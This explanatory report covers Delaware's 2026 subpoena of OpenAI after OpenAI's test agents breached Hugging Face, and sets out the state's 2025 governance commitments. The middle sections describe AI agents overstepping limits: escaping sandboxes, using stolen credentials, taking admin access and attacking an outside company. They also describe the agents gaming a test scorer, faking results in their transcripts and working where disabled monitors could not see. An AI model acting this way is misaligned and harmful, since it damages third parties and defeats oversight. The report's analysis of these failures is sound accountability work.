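# Delaware's 2026 subpoena of OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

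## What Delaware did and who is involved

The Delaware Department of Justice (Delaware DOJ), the office of the state's elected attorney general, is investigating OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Karl Baker (2026) gave the earliest public account on 2 November 2026 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, written for the news site Spotlight Delaware. Baker reported that the office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, an official order to hand over documents or give testimony before any lawsuit exists. The subpoena is not an accusation that OpenAI broke the law, and no court has ruled in the matter.

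In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models. The intrusion lasted days, and OpenAI did not notice it until well after the threat had passed and the FBI knew of it, according to the Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

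At least one other state has opened an inquiry into the hack, but Delaware has an unusual history with OpenAI. In October 2025, its attorney general let the company reorganize its business in return for promises on safety and governance that her office had negotiated (the 2025 commitments). Baker describes that decision as an approval, but she issued a Statement of No Objection, which means she declined to oppose the plan. Nobody outside her office and OpenAI can yet say whether the subpoena asks about the 2025 commitments.

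### What is public about the subpoena and what is not

Baker's report supports a short list of facts:

- The Delaware DOJ has served the subpoena, which means that it has formally delivered it. OpenAI therefore had it by 2 November 2026 at the latest.
- The recipient is the company behind ChatGPT.
- The investigation came after the Hugging Face hack, and Baker presents the hack as its occasion.

No copy of the subpoena has come to light, and neither has a Delaware DOJ press release about it. That leaves these points open:

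- The date of service. The second of November is the date of a news story, and delivery could have come days or weeks before.
- The requests. Delaware may want records of the July test alone, or it may want board papers, safety policies or material on other incidents.
- The deadline for OpenAI's answer.
- The statute under which the office acted. A state attorney general has several sources of investigative power, and the choice among them would give a first indication of what kind of case, if any, the office has in mind.
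- The legal entities that must respond. "OpenAI" is the everyday name for a group of companies with a nonprofit at its head.

Alabama's subpoena over the same hack is a useful comparison because its text is public. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) cites Section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of the state's deceptive trade practices law. He names six OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit, and extends the order to their parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. He defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about the incident. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the subpoena contains sixteen requests, six of which repeat almost word for word a letter that 15 attorneys general sent to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August.

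Alabama's subpoena is evidence only of what Alabama thought worth asking, not of what Delaware asked. Alabama acted under its own statute and borrowed much of its wording from a letter about the hack, while Delaware has a negotiated agreement with OpenAI that Alabama lacks. The two states may well want some of the same records.

OpenAI received other state subpoenas in 2026 that are easy to confuse with Delaware's. In June, before the hack, several states jointly subpoenaed the company about the safety of ChatGPT's users. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms*, connects that inquiry with complaints that the chatbot had encouraged people who were contemplating suicide or crime, and with questions about how OpenAI uses health data and other personal information. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details but had heard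 from none of them when it published, so it is unclear whether Delaware took part. At the start of October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another investigative subpoena, part of an inquiry his office had opened in September after the hack. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta wanted more detail on the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Unlike California's subpoena, which Bonta announced himself, the public source for Delaware's is a journalist.

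It is also unclear how OpenAI will respond to Delaware. The closest indication is its response to Alabama in August. According to The Next Web, spokesperson Nate Evans said then that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and that it would publish its findings and share a technical report with "relevant government authorities", which he did not name. Such a report could answer some of Delaware's questions, but OpenAI would decide what to include, whereas a subpoena lets the state choose what to request.

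### OpenAI, its agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. It had for-profit affiliates by 2019, and as computing costs grew, it looked for a structure that would bring in more investment. The resulting group, in place since October 2025, has two main parts.

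The OpenAI Foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name. It has no owners, and its board is supposed to pursue the mission. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the group and can halt a model's release.

OpenAI PBC, which runs the business, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the returns to stockholders. Directors of an ordinary corporation who gave up profit for a public goal could expect investors to complain, but this form gives directors room to do so. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, calls it "a clear and durable vehicle" for such companies in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

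The Foundation controls OpenAI PBC through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this power among the commitments that the state obtained. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation was to hold around one-quarter of the business, while Microsoft, the largest shareholder, held around 27%.

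The missing entity names matter because of this structure. A subpoena to the Foundation would go to the body whose board is responsible for the mission and whose committee oversees safety, while one to OpenAI PBC would go to the company that employs engineers and sells products. Delaware could also have addressed both, or defined its terms broadly, as Alabama did. Alabama's list doesn't name OpenAI PBC but covers it through its wording on subsidiaries and affiliates.

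The intruders in July were AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using computer tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers questions with text, an agent can run a command, read the result, decide what to try next and continue for hours without a person approving each step. This makes agents useful for testing computer security, but it also means a test can spread beyond the machines the testers intended. An agent has no legal standing, so investigators who want to know why one did something have to ask the company that built and ran it. That company has the logs and test instructions, and it employs the staff who were on duty.

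Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and related data. Nothing public suggests that Delaware is investigating the company, although it would be an obvious source of evidence about what the agents did inside its systems.

### Why a San Francisco company answers to Delaware

OpenAI and many of the people who could explain the July test are based in California, but the OpenAI nonprofit and OpenAI PBC are both incorporated in Delaware. A business may incorporate in a state where it has no offices, and many large American companies choose Delaware. A company that incorporates in a state accepts that state's rules on its internal affairs, such as who picks the board and what duties directors owe.

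Stockholders usually enforce those duties in a business corporation, but a nonprofit has no stockholders. Delaware law instead makes the attorney general the representative of the people a nonprofit exists to serve, such as a local hospital's patients. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". In practice, if the nonprofit's directors neglect its mission, the attorney general has standing to object on behalf of a public that could not easily do so itself.

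Mat Marshall, a spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intervention at the level of a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. For the OpenAI review, the attorney general's office brought in lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Company. They supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks. Lefkon's role in those talks doesn't establish that his unit issued the 2026 subpoena or that the subpoena is based on consumer law.

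Delaware's authority over the nonprofit is separate from the authority any state has over companies that do business with its residents. Alabama relies on the second kind, since OpenAI is not an Alabama company. Delaware could in principle use both, asking how OpenAI treated the public and whether the Foundation's directors did their job. It is unclear which authority Delaware is using now, because neither the statute nor the requests are public.

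OpenAI has itself called on this authority. In April 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California asking them to investigate Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Kwon accused Musk of repeatedly trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Seven months later, both offices were known to be investigating OpenAI's own conduct.

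### The attorney general from January 2027

Kathy Jennings, a Democrat and former state prosecutor, has been Delaware's attorney general since January 2019. The investigation became public just as her office was up for election on 3 November 2026, the day after Baker's report. Jennings won a third four-year term, beginning in January 2027, with 63.6% of the vote against 36.4% for the Republican David Graham.

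Jennings had won 71.2% of the vote in a three-way Democratic primary in September, and WHYY's *Incumbent Kathy Jennings wins Delaware’s Democratic primary for attorney general* (2026) described her as a heavy favorite for November. Her party kept every statewide office, according to Byrne's *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races* (2026). Baker's *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers* (2026) reported that the party has swept those offices in every election cycle since 2016.

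Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024, after news that the nonprofit planned to convert into a for-profit company. In September 2025, during the review, she and Bonta met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and then wrote to the company about "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to AP's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). When she issued the Statement of No Objection the following month, she said that she and Bonta had an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable to its responsibilities, including and especially safety", according to the Delaware Department of Justice announcement.

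That statement shows that she expected her office to keep supervising the 2025 agreement. She made it nine months before the hack, so it doesn't show whether she thinks OpenAI did anything wrong in July 2026. Because she was re-elected, the official who negotiated the 2025 commitments will also decide what to do with OpenAI's answers. It helps that she knows what the state asked for and why, but she could be a less detached judge of whether the agreement was strong enough, because a finding that it failed would reflect badly on her own work.

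Alabama and Iowa will have new attorneys general. Term limits barred Alabama's Steve Marshall from running again, and Katherine Robertson won the race to succeed him. Iowa's Brenna Bird, who led the August letter from 15 attorneys general, lost her seat to Nathan Willems. California voters re-elected Bonta, so both officials who negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 will still be in office in 2027.

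## The July 2026 hack and what OpenAI knew about it

The Delaware DOJ can start from a detailed public record of the hack, although OpenAI wrote much of it and could edit some of the rest. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, and released a long technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside inquiry the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI.

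### The test and its safeguards

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, which it does to decide what protections a model needs before release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to find and exploit a security flaw in a piece of software. According to Hugging Face's summary of its own later timeline, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating it. OpenAI was therefore the only party responsible for the test. It has not published the names of the managers who approved the test or the staff who were monitoring it.

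The agents ran on two models. One was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Officials have written in press releases that OpenAI "released" the model that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's post of 21 July may have encouraged the mistake by calling the research model a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI added that the model was an internal prototype and "was never intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product, but the copies in the test ran inside OpenAI with weaker safeguards than customers get. The hack was a failure to contain an internal test, and no customer was using the agents at the time. A regulator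 would need to consider this, because rules about unsafe products may not fit careless testing.

OpenAI relied mainly on isolation to keep the test safe. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with one another. The agents could reach an internal software store to install the programs they needed. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which automatically check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

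Switching off the filters is defensible, because a test with filters would understate what a model can do, but the missing monitors are harder to justify. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it amounts to an admission that the company had a suitable kind of safeguard and had not applied it.

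The test also contained many tasks that the agents probably could not complete honestly, and an agent that kept working on such a task had little left to try except cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the hack were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

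### Warnings from May to early July

On 8 July the agents got out of their test environment and reached the public internet. Other OpenAI agents had already done so in May, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff or monitoring systems detected part of the problem on several occasions.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note in the software store asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grew into an unauthorized message board. | No known response |
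| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. Others, in unrelated research, used exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. | Around this time an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the software store. | No known response until the next day's alert |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
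| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity made the software store crash. | Responders found signs of the break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |

The alert of 27 June is the most important of these for an investigator. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders knew which test was involved and that its agents were communicating through a message board. Yet OpenAI maintains that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. Both accounts can be true if the information never went beyond the on-call staff. OpenAI concedes that poor escalation contributed to the hack, but it hasn't published the messages and incident records that would show how far up the company the warnings went.

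OpenAI's public accounts of early July also differ. Its executives described the events on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) reported afterwards that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and revoked their ability to post more. Three weeks later, OpenAI described the clearing of the message board as a "side effect" of rebuilding the software store. If Fortune's version is right, somebody at OpenAI understood enough about the board to try to shut it down before the tests resumed, whereas in the later account OpenAI removed the board without understanding what it was.

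There is a smaller difference between two documents that OpenAI published on the same day. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the accompanying statement it wrote "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

A public interest law nonprofit has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own chronology supports part of this allegation. It shows that some staff knew by 27 June that agents were misbehaving, but it contains no evidence that anyone at OpenAI expected them to attack another company.

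### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day agents used their new access to enter Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, and stayed until 13 July. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The earliest were from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing on other companies' machines.

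The two companies' findings on what the agents reached fit together, though each company examined different records. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents:

- ran their own commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system;
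- copied some private data into public Hugging Face datasets, where outsiders could in principle have read it.

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. The only other customer records they read were technical data about search queries. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents altered a private code repository, but the change never went into a release.

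Hugging Face suffered the clearest harm. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. But its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 28 July Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the hack. It has not named all of those services. Agents stored stolen material in a customer's account at one of them, which the technical report identifies only as "Organization 1".

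None of these accounts identifies a consumer who lost money, and OpenAI says the hack did not affect its own customers' data. To show harm to the public, a state would therefore have to look beyond the losses described so far or rely on the danger the agents created. That danger was considerable, because the agents' credentials would have given them access to far more of Hugging Face than they used.

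### Who told whom, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. In its disclosure of 16 July, it blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" but could not identify the model. It also said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but according to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, places that contact on 16 July, using the chronology that OpenAI presented at Black Hat.

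OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. It had begun investigating a new alert on its own systems the day before, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI told Hugging Face to replace them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

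This chronology supports Reuters' reporting that OpenAI noticed the hack only after it was over. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* says two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized its agent was the source only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI gives a more precise date of 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI's 21 July post gave a more flattering impression. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the team had responded to an alert about OpenAI's own systems, six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. The post also described the test environment as "highly isolated" and left out the warnings of May and June, some of which OpenAI disclosed in August. OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary, so the omissions don't prove that it meant to mislead anyone.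 An investigator could check what the people who drafted the post knew by then.

OpenAI's chronology lists no report by the company to law enforcement or to any state. The July post mentions regular briefings for the Safety and Security Committee after the hack, but OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee first heard about the earlier warnings.

### The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

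Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two originally planned. They worked from records of about 1,300 agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had used the message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon took part. The test instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target program, so they did not call for an attack on an outside company. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical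 and outside their task.

Hugging Face at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI gave much the same reason in July. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the hack, concluded instead that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them get those answers accepted. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

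Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face, and the agents' motive matters less to a regulator than OpenAI's conduct. But the finding strengthens the case that OpenAI's design of the test contributed to the hack.

The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain faked results. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments, intended to deceive the scorer rather than people, but they could not exclude subtler fakes. Delaware would have to be careful with any agent logs OpenAI hands over, and should compare them with records from Hugging Face and other outside companies.

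The inquiry had serious limits, most of which the investigators state openly:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week of it.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators noted where this affected something important, such as details of how OpenAI had trained the research model.
- They had no access to the research model itself, which OpenAI had locked away.
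- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and being too generous to the agents.
- Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its response.

METR and Redwood took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week. Unless Delaware obtained the underlying documents, it would still depend on OpenAI's account of what the company's managers knew.

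### The 19 July break-in and other incidents

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about a second break-in, this time into OpenAI's own research computers, led the company to discover what had happened. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents then gained administrator control of a group of research machines. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

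In a separate test that day, a different internal model regained administrator access to the software store using a key that earlier agents had left behind. This model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but OpenAI says it was a distinct model that the company never meant to release.

On 28 July, while Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model, the company announced that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had reported that the model he was promoting was the one that had hacked the platform. The technical record supports OpenAI on this point. But OpenAI's statement covered only Hugging Face, and the public learned about the relative of Astra a month later. Because the outside investigators could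 not examine the events of 19 July, OpenAI's report remains the main account of them.

OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used a few outside accounts during other tests, without giving details. Anthropic and Meta both reported in the weeks after the hack that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the hack, the company responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Similar failures at other companies might show that the risk was hard to control, but they don't explain why OpenAI let the test continue after 27 June.

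### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It had found that this training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. On 26 August the largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was delaying Astra.

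OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan, with clearer rules on who must be told about a problem and who can stop a test. In July it had promised to review the hack under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

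These changes address the failures that OpenAI has admitted. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough, staff would probably have had to stop the test. In August, however, OpenAI said several of the changes were still under development, including a tool for halting tests across the company. The outside investigators did not assess any of the changes.

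## The conditions Delaware set for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

Nine months before the hack, OpenAI promised Delaware that its directors would put the company's mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. Jennings obtained this and the other 2025 commitments at the end of a review that ran from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025.

### How OpenAI's first plan changed

From 2019 until the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through a for-profit limited liability company. OpenAI capped the profits investors could earn, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained that while a charity ran OpenAI's business, the Delaware attorney general's authority over charities gave her considerable power over the business as well.

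OpenAI published its first restructuring plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Whitmer and other campaigners against the plan concluded that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, and that the attorneys general could no longer have supervised the company through their authority over charities.

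Jennings disclosed her investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief, according to Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*. Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, but Jennings and Bonta did not share his aim and went to court to protect the public interest, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Bonta also refused to let Musk sue OpenAI in California's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in Musk's federal case.

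On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the idea of taking control away from the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI still intended to abolish the profit caps.

Critics then turned to the duties of the new company's directors. In a letter a week later, Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have no primary duty to its mission unless its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, gives them one. Jennings and Bonta eventually obtained such a clause, but only for safety and security.

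For the rest of the review, Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before investors' returns. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her outside lawyers and Moelis analyzed the terms, and her office worked with Bonta's. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the two attorneys general wrote in their September letter about ChatGPT that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

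OpenAI gave California notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. Its agreement with Bonta is dated 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI filed the new company's certificate of incorporation.

### What Delaware agreed to

Public descriptions of the outcome differ widely. Virginia Business reported that Delaware's attorney general "approved the restructuring plan", and other accounts refer to an approved "for-profit conversion". Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, instead described an agreement for OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

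Jennings attached conditions to her decision not to oppose the transaction. The nonprofit kept control of the business and did not itself become a for-profit company. The business changed from a limited liability company to a public benefit corporation, OpenAI PBC. "Approved" fairly describes the practical effect of Jennings's decision, since she could have gone to court to block the plan, but the word suggests that she endorsed the new structure and leaves out the conditions.

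The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. New investment has probably reduced the Foundation's percentage since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that it could have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

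The Foundation has control regardless of that percentage because it holds the Class N shares, the only shares that carry the right to appoint OpenAI PBC's directors. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the original percentages and if every share counted in the vote, they would need about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold to remove a director it supported.

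### The eight published commitments

The Delaware DOJ announced eight commitments on 28 October 2025. Two are central to any inquiry into safety: the rule that directors may consider only the mission, and the powers of the Safety and Security Committee. The other six mostly concern who controls the company and who gets information.

| Commitment | Who must comply | What a breach would look like |
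|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI PBC's directors, and it can remove them. | OpenAI PBC and its stockholders | Somebody else appoints a director, or the company gives other shares a vote on appointments. |
| OpenAI PBC has the same mission as the Foundation and follows the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles. | OpenAI PBC | The company changes its stated mission or acts against the Charter. |
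| The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI PBC's. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. | Both boards | The chair joins the company's board, or the company withholds papers or excludes the chair from a meeting. |
| The Foundation has access to OpenAI PBC's research, models, staff and support. | OpenAI PBC | The company refuses a reasonable request. |
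| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, do not serve on OpenAI PBC's board. | The Foundation | The two lists of directors in late October 2026 show fewer than two such people. |
| The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. | The Foundation | Jennings learns of a change only after it has happened. |

An outsider could check some of these conditions from public records. Comparing the two boards' member lists would show how many directors are separate, and a change to the company's mission would appear in its certificate of incorporation. Withheld board papers or a refused request for staff would be much harder to find without internal documents.

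The Charter may offer less protection than it appears to in the table. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the promise in OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it must be there to legally bind the company.

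The two boards had the same members apart from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Almost everyone responsible for supervising the company was therefore also running it. A second Foundation director who was not on the company's board would help, but most of the Foundation's directors could still serve on both boards.

### The duty to consider only the mission

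On safety and security issues, OpenAI PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance several interests.

Suppose that safety work would delay a new model by three months and cost OpenAI a large contract. The directors could consider whether the delay would make the model safer, but not the lost revenue. They might still argue that a delay would help a less careful competitor and so harm humanity. The wording does not rule out that argument, which they could use to disguise a commercial motive.

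OpenAI put the rule in Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, which the company can't amend without the Foundation's written approval. This makes the rule harder to change than a board policy, as long as the Foundation is willing to refuse an amendment.

The conditions are less clear about which decisions count as safety and security issues. According to Not For Private Gain, both states' documents count all actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee's members. A matter is therefore covered once the committee has acted on it, but the wording gives little guidance on matters the committee never acts on. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that OpenAI could treat partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. OpenAI would find this difficult to defend for release dates, because the committee oversees deployment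 and can halt a release. It would be easier to defend for a decision to shift computing power from safety testing to product development.

Whether there was a breach would depend on the directors' reasons, which outsiders rarely see. The best evidence would be board minutes, presentations or messages showing that directors weighed a safety measure against revenue. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require a written record of each important committee decision at the time it was made.

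### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

Delaware required the committee to remain part of the Foundation's board and not move to OpenAI PBC. In November 2025 the committee's members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman.

The committee may oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development includes training and testing a model before customers can use it. If the commitment had covered only deployment, OpenAI could have argued that its internal work was outside the committee's authority. But the committee oversees "processes and practices", so it doesn't necessarily have to review every test. It could meet its responsibility by checking how OpenAI isolates and monitors tests in general, and who is told about alerts.

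California's agreement with OpenAI required the Foundation and OpenAI PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its earlier practice. Not For Private Gain finds the same requirement in Delaware's Statement. The contract is not public, and neither is the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority. They would show whether OpenAI must ask the committee before acting or the committee must step in on its own initiative. If OpenAI must ask first, acting without approval would be a breach, as would concealing a safety practice that the committee wanted to review.

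The committee can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk. Its strongest measure is to halt a model's release, which it can do even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself, in its Preparedness Framework, so this clause lets the committee apply a stricter standard than the company's own.

The commitment gives the committee the power to stop a release without specifying when to use it. OpenAI PBC would clearly breach the commitment if it released a model against the committee's orders. But if the committee allowed a dangerous release, Delaware would have to ask whether the committee's members had failed in their duties as Foundation directors. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

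Whitmer was more worried about whether the committee could do the work. He thought it would be "a big failure mode" to leave the job to four volunteer directors without staff. A committee that relies on OpenAI's managers to report problems can easily miss any that they miss.

### An internal test of an unreleased model

To measure how well an unreleased model can hack, OpenAI staff might switch off its safety filters and run thousands of copies without automatic monitoring, much as they did in July 2026. The commitments apply unevenly to such a test.

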